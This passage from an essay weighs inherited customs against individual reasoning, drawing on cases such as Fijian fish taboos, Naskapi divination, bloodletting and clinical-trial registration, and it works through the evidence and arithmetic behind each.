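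To find out whether the rules work, Henrich and Henrich asked 75 mothers when they had suffered fish poisoning in their adult lives.

| Period of life | Chance of poisoning per year | Compared with the rest of adult life |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% | |
| Pregnant | 4.3% | 39% lower |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8% | 31% lower |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% | 61% lower |

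The paper's main figures are a 30% reduction during pregnancy and a 60% reduction during breastfeeding. The 30% matches the figure for the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, which is a fairer comparison than the whole pregnancy because many women can't stand the smell of any fish in the first three months.

These figures rely on recall and a small number of cases. The mothers had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant, or about 200 years in total. At 4.3% a year, that is roughly nine poisonings, compared with 14 at the usual rate. Women may also eat differently in pregnancy for reasons unrelated to custom. *Food Aversions and Cravings during Pregnancy on Yasawa Island, Fiji* (2016) reports that pregnant women mostly develop aversions to foods that could worsen the difficulties of pregnancy. However, Henrich and Henrich found that the foods that disgusted women were not the forbidden ones.

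Breastfeeding women were poisoned less often than pregnant women, even though they have fewer rules to follow. Only 52% of those asked said breastfeeding women must avoid shark, and 30% said sea turtle, compared with 87% and 90% for pregnancy. The researchers suggest that a woman's resistance to toxins recovers after pregnancy. If so, the taboo accounts for only some of the 61%. The researchers also say their figures don't prove the taboos reduce poisoning, because nearly every woman follows the main rules and there was hardly anyone to compare them with. The study didn't measure whether the babies were healthier.

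### What the women knew

The women had mostly learned the rules from their families. In *Adaptive Taboos*, the supplement to their paper, Henrich and Henrich report that 77% of the women mentioned their mothers, 61% their grandmothers and 37% their mothers-in-law. Only 4% mentioned direct experience, and all of them also mentioned other people. In two of the villages, 23% had also learned from "wise women", whom their neighbours respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Henrich and Henrich think that learning from these women keeps the rules accurate when families make mistakes in passing them on.

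The third village complicates this explanation. Nobody there mentioned wise women, and only 8% mentioned other elders, but the women reported the same taboos on toxic fish. The researchers note that most adults there work at a luxury hotel, which may have changed whom people look up to. They expect the taboos to drift over the next few generations, which a later study could check.

When the researchers asked why women should avoid these fish, the answers varied widely. Some women said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin and that moray eel would give it smelly joints. Many didn't know, and some said nothing would happen. Henrich had the impression that people were making up reasons because he had asked for them. Mercier and Sperber would expect people to respond this way when asked for reasons, and the answers suggest that the women hadn't adopted the rules because of an argument.

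The women knew something about the danger, however. Their language has a term for "poison fish" that covers moray eel, barracuda, rock cod and red snapper, and many women used it when listing the foods they avoided. About two-thirds of mothers could describe a case in which breaking a taboo had harmed a baby, though many were repeating the same few stories. A woman who knew only that some fish make people ill, and that a pregnant woman should be careful, could have worked out most of the list. She would probably have missed shark and turtle, which the villagers don't count as poison fish.

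Reasoning therefore probably wouldn't have led these women into serious trouble. The taboo covers species that a cautious person would avoid anyway, plus a few less obvious ones. The women also don't follow it on faith alone. Most said that people would be angry with anybody who broke the rules and would scold her, often explaining that she could hurt the baby.

About a fifth of the women also said that pregnant women must not eat freshwater eels, which carry no ciguatera. These women agreed less with their neighbours about the other foods too. Henrich and Henrich suggest that they had received unclear information and extended the rule about moray eels to a similar-looking animal. If so, the women's own inferences caused the mistake, but it led only to a little needless caution.

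### Taboos that do harm

A single successful taboo doesn't show how often taboos succeed. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites many studies from Asia and Africa in which custom keeps pregnant women from eating nourishing foods such as milk, eggs, fruit and nuts. Such rules contribute to undernutrition in mothers and their babies. A woman who used reasoning to reject one of these rules would be better off.

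Benefits are also easy to find once one looks for them. Sikuani women in Colombia avoid large, sharp-toothed and carnivorous fish during pregnancy because they believe the spirits who protect water animals would make them ill. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* suggests that the custom may have to do with toxins that build up in predators, such as pesticides and heavy metals. This resembles the Fijian case. The fish may well be worth avoiding today, but pesticides are far too recent to explain how an old custom arose.

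Studying every custom of one kind would avoid the problem of hand-picked examples. Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman came close to this when they collected 4,578 recipes from traditional cookbooks around the world. Cooks in hot countries, where meat spoils quickly, used more spices, especially those that kill bacteria best. Henrich takes this as a sign that spicy cooking evolved to protect people from bad food. But many spices grow best in hot countries, and neighbouring cuisines borrow from each other, so the same pattern could appear even if spices had never protected anyone from food poisoning. Reasoning is also unlikely to make people give up spices, since people who grow up with chillies love them.

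The Scholar's Stage, a blog that quotes Henrich's cases at length, concludes that people have no way to tell which of their traditions survive because they help and which are accidents that one generation passed to the next.

### The hunter and the coin

To decide where to hunt caribou, the Naskapi of Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade over hot coals until it cracked, then read the cracks and burnt spots as a map. In 1957 Omar Khayyam Moore proposed that this helped them because the map had nothing to do with where the caribou were, and so kept hunters from going back to the same places too often. Henrich adopts the idea and compares the hunt to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. The hunter is like the player who wants a match, since he wants to be where the caribou are while they want to be somewhere else.

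Suppose a hunter choosing between two valleys returns 70% of the time to the one where he last killed something. If the caribou have learned to avoid that valley, he meets them only on the 30% of hunts when he goes to the other one. If he tosses a coin instead, he meets them half the time, whichever valley they choose.

But the caribou may not always avoid the valley of the last kill. If *c* is the chance that they are there, the hunter who follows his habit meets them with probability 0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *c*).

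| Chance that the caribou are in the valley of the last kill | Hunter who returns 70% of the time | Hunter who tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 50% |
| 30% | 42% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 50% |

Flipping a coin guards against clever prey, but it keeps the hunter from taking advantage of prey with regular habits. Caribou follow migration routes and food, so a hunter who has just seen them somewhere may do well to go back. Information is even more useful when there are many places to look. With ten valleys, a hunter who picks one at random finds the herd 10% of the time. If a neighbour saw caribou in one of them yesterday, picking at random is better only if the chance that they are still there has fallen below 10%.

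The argument therefore depends on whether, and how strongly, caribou avoid places where people have hunted them. To test it, researchers would need records of where herds went after successful hunts. Henrich describes the ritual and reasons from the game, but he gives no such records.

The bone's readings also have to be unrelated to the hunter's habits. Henrich says only that the cracks were "probably" random for this purpose, and they needn't have been perfectly random. Suppose the bone points to the northern valley 70% of the time, and the caribou always avoid the valley where the last hunt took place. The hunter meets them whenever the bone points to a different valley from last time, which happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. That is less than the 50% he would get by tossing a coin, but more than the 30% he gets by following his habit. However, somebody has to interpret the cracks,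 and an experienced hunter may see in them the valley he already had in mind. He would then fall back into the habit the ritual is supposed to break. Testing this would require comparing a series of readings with the places of recent kills and the hunters' prior expectations.

The mathematics of this case is sound, but the behaviour of the caribou and the randomness of the bones are assumptions. As Henrich presents it, this is a clever hypothesis supported by much less evidence than the Fijian case.

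Henrich also argues that the practice works better if people don't understand it. If Naskapi hunters stopped believing that bones could foretell the future, they would probably go back to trusting their hunches. That is plausible for a hunter who only doubts the bones. But a hunter who also understood the matching game would know that he needed some way to be unpredictable, and could keep using the bones or toss a coin. The danger here is partial understanding, as it was for Henrich's imaginary mother, who worked out only that processing removes the bitter taste.

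### Birds and rice fields

The Kantu' of Borneo choose where to plant rice by watching for bird omens, which depend on the kind of bird, where it appears and how it calls. The anthropologist Michael Dove argues that this protects them from two bad habits. They tend to think that a place that has just flooded is unlikely to flood again soon, and they copy neighbours who had a good harvest. Following the omens spreads their fields around almost at random.

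This benefit differs from the one proposed for the Naskapi, because floods don't respond to where farmers plant. Suppose that in one year out of five a flood ruins the fields by the river, and in another year out of five a drought ruins the fields on the hills. If ten households all copy last year's best farmer and plant by the river, there is a 20% chance that they all lose their crop. If each household picks river or hill at random, each still has a 20% chance of losing its crop, but the chance that all ten lose it together is 0.4 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.04%. Choosing at random doesn't improve any household's average harvest, but the village benefits because someone nearly always has rice to share.

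That makes it harder to explain how the custom spread. Henrich suggests that farmers who followed the birds did better over a lifetime, so others copied them. In this example they would do no better than anyone else, except that they could help or borrow from neighbours whose fields had survived. Following the birds could improve their harvests if their own judgement was worse than chance, for instance if recently flooded land is more likely to flood again and the Kantu' are drawn to it. To find out, researchers would have to compare harvests from fields chosen by omen with those from fields chosen by judgement.

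Henrich's best evidence is geographic. Bird augury seems to have spread through the region's farming peoples since rice arrived in the seventeenth century. It is missing or less developed among foragers, groups who took up rice only recently, and groups in northern Borneo who irrigate their fields. The first two gaps would also appear if augury had simply spread along with rice growing, as a song or a style of house might. The farmers who irrigate are stronger evidence, because they grow rice but depend less on the weather. However, they live in a different part of the island and may have had less contact with people who practise augury.

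## Does culture guard people against bad arguments, or keep bad beliefs alive?

Bird omens scatter the Kantu' rice fields only as long as farmers obey them. A farmer who asks how a bird could know where the river will flood won't get a good answer, and may go back to copying whatever produced last year's best harvest. If many useful practices are this hard to defend, a culture that discouraged questions would keep more of them. Phil Goetz and Scott Alexander think cultures do something like this. Goetz argues that people inherit habits of ignoring the dangerous parts of their beliefs, and Alexander argues that they inherit defences against reasoning itself.

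### Converts and lifelong believers

*Reason as memetic immune disorder* starts with A. J. Jacobs, a writer who tried to obey every commandment in the Bible for a year. Jacobs found that many of them were impossible, illegal or embarrassing to follow, and that this bothered few of the Americans who call the Bible the word of God. Goetz also remembers missionaries' stories about people in remote places who had read the Bible for the first time. Some refused to be taught by women, some wanted everyone in the village to confess every sin to everyone else, and some expected God to cure their diseases.

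Goetz's explanation is that Europeans had lived with Christianity for nearly two thousand years and reached an unspoken agreement about which parts to ignore. The new converts received the text without the agreement. Goetz thinks secular beliefs work the same way. Americans long held that all people are equal, while blind spots kept them from freeing slaves or letting women vote. Someone who reasons away the blind spots and keeps the belief will start to act on it.

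That example counts against the idea that blind spots protect people, because the blind spots in this case protected slaveholders, and the people who reasoned from equality to abolition were right.

The converts' zeal also has other possible explanations. One reader answered Goetz that people have to be unusually zealous to change religion as adults. This explanation fits individual converts better than whole villages, where many people presumably converted because their neighbours did. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier suggests that new recruits to radical movements say outrageous things to "burn bridges", since a person whom everyone else shuns has to stay loyal to the group. He admits that this is hypothetical.

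Mercier also has an explanation for the lifelong believers. In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, excerpts from the same interview, he distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold just as firmly but seldom act on. The intuitive belief that a desk is in the way keeps people from trying to walk through it. But people who believe in a vast conspiracy often talk about it openly, while someone who had really caught their boss shredding documents would be afraid to. If most religious doctrines are reflective beliefs, people can ignore the awkward ones without any help from their culture. To test this against Goetz's idea, researchers could compare converts with people who grew up in a faith and became devout as adults. Both groups chose to be zealous, but only the converts lack the inherited blind spots.

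If Goetz is right about the converts, they were missing part of a culture, like farmers who receive manioc without the whole recipe, but they were not necessarily reasoning more than other believers. His evidence that reasoning itself is harmful is weaker. He cites a 2005 newspaper article on 75 Muslim terrorists and says that more than half had gone to Western colleges. He suggests that they learned there to follow beliefs to their logical conclusions. But anyone planning an attack in the West needs people who speak the language and can get a visa, and would recruit former students regardless of how college had affected their thinking.

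### What Alexander adds to Henrich

In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander takes the examples of manioc, taboos and divination from Henrich but draws two further conclusions from them.

One possibility is that a culture's most important techniques are those that stop people from questioning it. Alexander mentions the beliefs that anyone who doesn't conform is probably a witch and that a god will torture people forever for breaking a dietary rule. Fairy tales can teach the same lesson. In one he invents, a wizard warns a prince never to nod at a badger, the prince eventually does, and his empire turns to dust.

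Some communities do enforce their customs. The Fijian women, for example, expected a scolding if they ate shark. But fear of being called a witch protects harmful customs as well as useful ones. Witchcraft accusations also do harm themselves, since communities have killed people they took for witches. Whether such defences make people better off depends on how many of the protected customs are worth having, and a few hand-picked examples can't show that.

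Alexander also concludes that people are bad at reasoning because natural selection worked against it, since most of those who tried it died. This explanation competes with the argumentative theory but fits the experiments less well. If natural selection had worked against reasoning, people should be poor at all of it, but they are fairly good at judging other people's arguments, and one student with a proof can convince a whole group. People whose ancestors survived by deferring to others also shouldn't discount advice as much as adults do, though Alexander could point to the children who copied useless steps with the puzzle box.

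### When more argument makes things worse

Alexander's next essay on Slate Star Codex, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, gives a better reason to worry about argument. He calls a weapon symmetric if it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, as violence does. Reasoning is supposed to be asymmetric, because people who are right should find it easier to prove their case. He asks whether, on some questions, reasoning gives the advantage to people who are wrong.

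He calls such a question an epistemic trap. Suppose ten equally strong arguments bear on a policy, four in favour and six against, and the four in favour are the easiest to understand. Someone who has heard none of them is undecided. After hearing the four easiest, she is firmly in favour, and she has to understand nine before the arguments against outnumber those in favour. She could judge each argument she hears fairly and still be worse informed than when she had heard none.

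A public debate can fail to get past the arguments that are easiest to make. Alexander thinks the United States should pay members of Congress and cabinet secretaries a million dollars a year. He estimates that this would cost each person two dollars in tax, and that slightly better decisions about trillions of dollars would repay it many times over. He expects to lose the argument on television to anyone who asks why politicians should get a raise while single mothers struggle on the minimum wage. Mercier and Sperber expect the best-defended option to win when people disagree, but on a question like this, which option is best defended may depend on how long everyone is willing to listen.

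The essay's main historical example is Britain around 1900. According to Alexander, the more British people knew about economics and social science, the more likely they were to be socialists. The socialist leader Edward Pease wrote that nobody seriously defended competition between rival traders any more. Alexander thinks the first good arguments against central planning, by Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, came a quarter of a century later. Yet Britain never became communist. Many poor and middle-class people opposed communism for reasons like king, country and God, and Alexander thinks they turned out to be right. He says it is hard to tell whether this was a coincidence or whether cultural evolution had produced both capitalism and attitudes that protected it.

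The example is weaker than it looks. It treats socialism and communism as one proposal, but Pease's Fabian Society wanted gradual change through Parliament, not a revolution. After 1945 a Labour government nationalised coal and the railways and founded the National Health Service, so whether the traditionalists were right depends on which part of the programme is meant. Some good objections were also available, since Herbert Spencer had published a well-known attack on socialism in 1884. Russia's tsar, church and many traditions also did not prevent a revolution there in 1917.

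People who oppose every large change will also be right whenever a change is bad. British people appealed to God and tradition against votes for women as well. To show that cultural evolution was at work, a historian would have to list the major reforms proposed over a century or two and find that people's traditional loyalties led them to oppose the bad ones more strongly than the good ones.

### What selection rewards

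A custom lasts if people keep adopting it and passing it on. Alexander accepts that its survival doesn't show whether it is ethical. Many cultures probably came to eat meat because it is nourishing, and the animals' suffering didn't affect whether the habit spread.

The West's habit of questioning tradition is about five hundred years old and has passed the same test. Alexander points out that people who had it conquered the world and landed on the moon. Anyone who defers to successful traditions should therefore defer to this one. The habit is also older than the bird augury in Borneo that Henrich treats as a cultural adaptation, which weakens the objection that five centuries is too short for slow harms to appear.

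A custom can even spread because it doesn't work. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* describes a model in which people copy the treatments they see others using. Suppose one cough remedy works in two days, while another does nothing and the cough lasts ten. Each day of treatment has a 10% chance of leading a neighbour to see the remedy and take it up. On average, the good remedy gains 0.2 users per illness and the useless one gains 1. If patients give up the useless remedy after five days, it still gains 0.5.

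People who ask how a treatment turned out can be misled too, because those it worked for are more eager to talk about it. De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet with a clinical trial of it. After about six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93%) reported losing at least 10 kg, but only 19 of 71 people in the trial (27%) had lost that much. Fake reviews probably don't explain the gap, since it was about as large in every period from 1996 to 2012.

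The same bias can give a useless treatment a good reputation. Suppose 30% of patients recover with or without it, and 60% of those who recover tell their friends, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of patients report a recovery and 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% report a failure, so 72% of the reports people hear are about recoveries.

### Cultural attraction

These examples still involve people copying what they see or hear. Sperber's theory of cultural attraction adds that people also change what they receive, often in the same direction. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. Students taking notes will mostly write it correctly because they reconstruct the word, whereas faithful copying would have preserved the mistake. Claidière and colleagues use the term "attractor" for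 a form that people tend to converge on in this way.

A bad practice can be an attractor too. In a hypothetical example, people pass on advice about treating a fever. One in five who hear "rest" recommend bleeding instead, because it feels more like doing something, and one in twenty who hear "bleeding" recommend rest. If 1% of people favour bleeding at first, 21% do after one round of advice and 76% after ten. The share levels off at 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, whether bleeding helps or harms patients.

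A tradition that stays the same for centuries may just be one that human minds find easy to reproduce, in which case its age is no sign that generations of selective copying have tested it. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, illustrates this with a faulty photocopier that makes every copy a little darker than the original. If someone keeps copying the copies, they end up with a black page. From then on the machine copies perfectly, and a visitor would think nothing was wrong with it.

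Morin also thinks traditions are passed on largely through argument and selective trust, rather than mainly through blind copying. If that is right, Alexander is wrong to present reasoning mainly as a threat to tradition, because many traditions depend on people giving reasons for them.

Cultural attraction doesn't contradict Henrich's theory, since Claidière and colleagues regard selection as a special case of attraction. The two sides disagree about how much selective copying explains. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found that researchers had used the term in four different ways. Explanations based on attraction can also be circular if the only evidence that a practice appeals to people is that many of them have it, so researchers have to measure the appeal separately.

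### Why people bled the sick

In *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015) considered three explanations for the success of this treatment, which doctors in the West used for centuries. It might have worked, the prestige of ancient physicians might have helped it spread, or people might find it appealing.

They first searched eHRAF, a database of anthropologists' reports. Many unrelated cultures practise bloodletting, for different illnesses and in different ways, which would be surprising if the practice depended on its medical benefits or on the prestige of Greek and Roman doctors. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that about a third of cultures have practised it. Bloodletting is useless except for rare conditions such as excess iron. It usually does little harm, but not always. When George Washington had a throat infection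 in 1799, his doctors took about two and a half litres of blood, roughly half of what an adult has, and he died.

Miton and colleagues then ran three experiments in the United States in which people passed stories along a chain. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies, and the versions that survived best were also the most common around the world. In the third experiment, a story about someone accidentally cutting themselves could turn into one about bloodletting.

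The last result is the most impressive, because it shows people adding the treatment to a story that didn't contain it. But Americans have read about bloodletting in history books, so they may have been recalling what they had read. Remembering a story about a cure is also easier than undergoing it. And if only a third of cultures practise bloodletting, the attraction can't be overwhelming. Mercier thinks the underlying intuition is that something bad has to come out of a sick body, which people can also act on with laxatives, sweating or drugs that cause vomiting.

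According to Mercier, people practised bloodletting before they had the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids, or humours, and the theory then justified the practice. Village healers could say that something bad was inside the patient. In a city like ancient Rome, where physicians competed for patients, the one with the best explanation had an advantage. Some historians suggest that bleeding served social purposes more than medical ones, but *The Open Body Closed*, a study of nineteenth-century Swedish medicine, disputes this. If the doctors were honestly trying to cure people, neither the tradition nor centuries of educated argument corrected their mistake, and the arguments probably helped to keep it going.

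A recent experiment shows that an appealing mistake can survive even when people copy successful people. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 480 people to feed nine plants in a virtual field. Blue nutrients cost 2 points each, yellow ones 6 and red ones 10. The colours made no difference to the harvest, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, for a total of 18 points. Participants worked in chains of four generations. From the second generation on, they saw the scores and advice of three earlier participants and chose one participant to learn from.

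Scores rose by about 17 points per generation in the half of the chains where the plants were grey, but did not reliably improve in the half where the plants were coloured. Many participants in the coloured chains matched the nutrients to the plants, giving red to a red plant and a mixture of red and blue to a purple one, which cost about five times as much as the best solution. Participants in these chains chose to learn from the highest scorer 78% of the time, compared with 72% in the grey chains. But they tried fewer solutions, so most of the people they could learn from had made the same mistake.

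The mistake was harder to notice in the game because players who matched colours lost about 70 points unnecessarily, while the harvest from nine plants could vary by luck between 540 and 900. The chains with grey plants faced the same random variation and still improved, but they didn't start from a shared wrong idea. Participants may also have made the mistake because they assumed the game's designer wanted them to match the colours. People looking for a medicine can't reason that way unless they believe somebody designed the plants for them, as some herbalists did.

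### Are people easy to persuade?

Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that arguments don't easily change people's minds. This challenges the idea that culture has to protect people from arguments, which assumes that they are easily persuaded. Harkness (2020) reports his view that we more often fail to trust when we should than trust when we shouldn't. According to *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, unintuitive claims have trouble spreading unless something, such as a good argument, overcomes listeners' tendency to reject what conflicts with their beliefs.

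Mercier also disputes the common view that our ancestors were gullible and slowly learned to be suspicious. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is, because they have little reason to trust anybody. If our ancestors were similar, humans started out closed to information and became more open as they got better at checking it. A person whose checks failed would then go back to being stubborn, so they wouldn't need a fear of witches to keep them from believing strangers.

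The anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict agrees that people are not generally gullible but argues that Mercier underestimates deception. In its view, people who reject what conflicts with their views are credulous about what fits them, and deceivers can exploit that. Mercier describes in the book giving twenty euros to a man who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet, partly because it is awkward to call someone a fraud to his face. The blog argues that shamans, sorcerers and secret societies have long exploited this kind of reluctance. It adds that the failures of modern propaganda are weak evidence about persuasion in the small groups in which humans evolved.

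These objections concern people who exploit existing beliefs and manners, and tradition often helps them do it. A shaman has more to gain than his patients do from a custom of not questioning shamans. So even if the blog is right about deception, it doesn't follow that people need more deference to protect them.

Mercier's position is compatible with part of Alexander's worry. He says good arguments change people's minds quite easily, and someone who wants to stop putting ash in the corn meal has a fairly good argument. Vigilance towards other people also doesn't protect a person from a conclusion she reaches alone, as Henrich's imaginary Tukanoan mother does. But Mercier's evidence does rule out the idea that people without cultural defences would believe whatever a clever stranger told them.

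The same wariness can keep people from adopting a good practice. Mercier notes that a minority has opposed vaccination in every society that introduced it, beginning with Britain about two centuries ago. Opponents once said that the smallpox vaccine would turn people into cows, and more recently that vaccines cause autism. He thinks these changing reasons come from the same intuition, that one shouldn't inject a healthy baby with something related to a disease. If so, refuting one reason does little good, because people can find another.

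### When culture corrects mistakes

For Henrich's strong claim to hold, a practice's benefits must be too hard for one person to see but large enough for selective copying to spread the practice. The Fijian fish taboos may meet both conditions. At the rates the mothers reported, each would have an average of about 0.12 poisonings over all her pregnancies, compared with 0.19 if pregnancy made no difference. No woman could learn from her own pregnancies whether the rules worked. Across all the mothers, the difference is about five poisonings, which neighbours might notice if some families followed the rules and others didn't.

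When a benefit is much smaller than this, or takes decades to appear, learners can hardly see it either, and whatever appeals to people is likely to win. When it is much larger, people don't need culture to protect them from their own reasoning, because they can see what happens when they stop the practice. Culture is therefore most useful as a guard when the benefit falls between these extremes, and only while people's practices differ enough to compare. Nearly every woman on Yasawa now follows the main rules, so nobody would find out if one of those rules became useless.

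Whether discouraging questions does any good also depends on how quickly people notice harm. Suppose one in five proposed changes to a village's customs would do 10 points of good a year, and the other four would each do 10 points of harm. If the village accepts and keeps every change, it loses an average of 6 points a year per change, so forbidding change would be better. If it drops the harmful changes after a year and keeps the good ones, the average change brings 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 10 = 32 points over 20 years. Forbidding change is better only if the harm takes more than five years to notice. On these numbers, a rule against questioning would protect people from a poison that takes decades to act, but it would leave them much worse off when the harm appears within weeks, as it does with konzo.

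Trying changes in a few places first, as Alexander recommends, limits the harm of a bad change and lets everybody compare the results with places that didn't adopt it. This works less well if observers treat each follower of a custom as independent evidence for it. For example, a thousand families who bleed their sick because their parents did have not each tested bloodletting independently. *Majority rules*, a review of how people use majority opinion, found that they sometimes take into account that members of a majority got their views from the same source and sometimes overlook it.

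A custom can also last because the people it hurts aren't the ones who decide whether to keep it. Footbinding crippled girls but gave their families a better chance of marrying them well. Parents who copied their most successful neighbours would have kept binding their daughters' feet, even though everyone could see the harm.

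## Which shared rules make argument correct errors?

Argument can correct mistakes only if people are free to object, and a custom like footbinding is unlikely to end unless somebody argues against it openly. But the same freedom threatens useful customs that nobody can explain, such as adding wood ash to corn meal.

Cultures can partly avoid this conflict by passing on rules about how to disagree. People may follow such a rule without thinking about it, as the cooks follow their recipe, and still use it to question other things.

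### Inherited rules for disagreeing

Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of the Canadian Supreme Court, where the lowest-ranking judges state their views first, before hearing their seniors. The Great Sanhedrin, an assembly in ancient Israel, did the same. If nine judges each reach the right verdict 65% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will be right 83% of the time. If the chief justice speaks first and the other eight go along, the court will be right only 65% of the time.

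The secret ballot also protects people's independence, since a landlord or employer can't punish a vote he doesn't know about. France put it in its constitution in 1795, and the version most countries now use began in Tasmania in 1856. But voters who keep their choice secret don't have to justify it to anyone, so secrecy may also make their opinions less considered.

Henrich and Muthukrishna think such rules can spread because organizations that produce more reliable knowledge do better than their rivals. They offer little evidence that these rules spread for that reason. A court seldom finds out whether its verdict was right, so other courts would have trouble knowing which procedure to copy.

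People also inherit standards of evidence. For more than two thousand years, specialists in dream interpretation helped Chinese emperors make important decisions. A physicist today may propose a new kind of particle, but can't support the proposal with a dream or a passage from the Gospel of John. Most people who reject dreams as evidence inherited their doubt without examining the case for dreams, just as they reject witchcraft without having examined the evidence against it. A shared standard is useful even to people who can't justify it, because two people who disagree about what counts as evidence are unlikely to convince each other.

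Courts combine several of these rules. Each lawyer has a reason to look for faults in the other side's case and has to answer the faults the other side finds. Both know in advance what evidence the law allows them to use, and a written record lets an appeal court check the reasoning later. Mercier says argument works best when people share some incentives, which opposing lawyers don't. Courts deal with this by leaving the decision to a judge or jury with no stake in the outcome, so the lawyers don't have to persuade each other.

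### Scientists are biased too

*Natural born arguers*, an article about teaching, reports that the benefits of training people to avoid biases have been short-lived, and that people who learn about biases easily spot them in others but miss their own. Scientists have had more training than most people, but Mercier and Heintz (2013) argue in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning* that scientists are biased in the same way as everyone else.

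In a 1977 experiment that Mercier and Heintz review, Michael Mahoney asked psychologists to assess an invented article. They were much more critical when its results contradicted their theories. Some of that could be sensible, since a surprising result is more likely to be wrong. But they also gave lower marks to the way the article presented its data, which has nothing to do with how plausible the result is. Kevin Dunbar and his colleagues observed scientists in their laboratories and found that the scientists blamed technical problems for nearly 90% of the results that didn't fit their expectations.

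Biased scientists can still reach the right answer. The physicist Robert Millikan measured the smallest unit of electric charge by watching drops of oil fall. His rival Felix Ehrenhaft thought that smaller charges existed, and used Millikan's data to calculate a wide spread of values. Millikan was right and won the Nobel Prize in 1923. Decades later, the historian Gerald Holton found from Millikan's notebooks that his 1913 paper had reported only 58 of 140 observations. Millikan's belief in a smallest charge had helped him decide which observations to trust. Ehrenhaft and Holton could check his work because he had published data and kept his notebooks.

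Mercier and Heintz attribute the success of science to the conditions under which scientists argue. In the laboratory meetings that Dunbar observed, junior scientists offered easy excuses for awkward results, and their colleagues refuted those excuses. Senior scientists looked for other explanations from the start, presumably because they had learned which objections to expect. Scientists also have more to lose from weak arguments than Sarah and Martin do, since journals can reject their papers and their reputations can suffer.

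Isaac Newton is their most striking example. He filled the *Principia* with mathematical demonstrations, knowing other experts would attack it, but wrote vague allegories in alchemical notes he never meant to publish. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a finished book against private notes. Alchemists also had no agreed standard of proof for Newton to meet, even if he had wanted to publish.

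The historical studies that Mercier and Heintz cite don't support the physicist Max Planck's view that scientists hardly ever change their minds and that new theories win only when their opponents die. Geologists developed the theory of plate tectonics in the mid-1960s, and by the end of the 1970s nearly 90% of an American sample considered it established. In studies of other new theories, older scientists were barely slower to accept them than younger ones. Shared standards for judging arguments seem to speed up acceptance. Most leading mathematicians accepted Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem within a few years, although it wrecked a central research programme. In the human sciences, where people disagree about what a good argument looks like, rival schools can last indefinitely.

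Mahoney's reviewers are still a problem for the theory, because they were judging somebody else's work and did so unfairly. Mercier and Heintz answer that a reviewer alone with an article starts thinking of objections that nobody is there to answer. This explanation fits what Mercier says about newspaper readers, but it again reclassifies evaluation as production after the results are known. If it is right, critics need to hear replies to their objections before they decide, so journals should let authors respond to reviews before rejecting their papers.

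### Answering to an audience

In psychology, people are accountable when they expect to have to justify their views to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on the subject and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care more about accuracy and sound method than about getting a particular answer.

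The psychologist Philip Tetlock's explanation is that people prefer to save effort. Suppose an intelligence analyst has to report on whether a country is building nuclear weapons. If she knows what her boss believes, the easiest thing is to agree. If she has already committed herself in an earlier report, she will look for ways to defend it. But if she has no position yet and can't guess her boss's, she has to anticipate objections from either side. People reasoning alone can therefore be fairly even-handed when they are preparing for a listener whose views they can't predict. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason alone to get ready for arguments.

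Tetlock and Mellers list studies with opposite results in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. In some, accountability made people's probability estimates more accurate and led them to take contrary evidence more seriously. In others, it made people spend more on ventures that were already losing money, or attend to details that were barely informative. Whether accountability helps therefore depends on specifics that a demand to "hold someone accountable" leaves out.

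Helpful conditions may be rare at work, where most employees have a good idea of what their boss or client wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

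Scientists usually face their critics after writing up their results, when they have a conclusion to defend. Trial registration makes researchers answerable for some of their choices earlier. Before enrolling patients, they publicly name the primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the treatment works.

Researchers need this rule because they measure many things in each trial. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measurement by luck. If researchers take 20 independent measurements, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Someone with myside bias could then sincerely decide that this was the measurement that mattered.

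In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

| Effect on the primary outcome | Published before 2000, none registered before publication | Published from 2000, all registered before publication |
|---|---|---|
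| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

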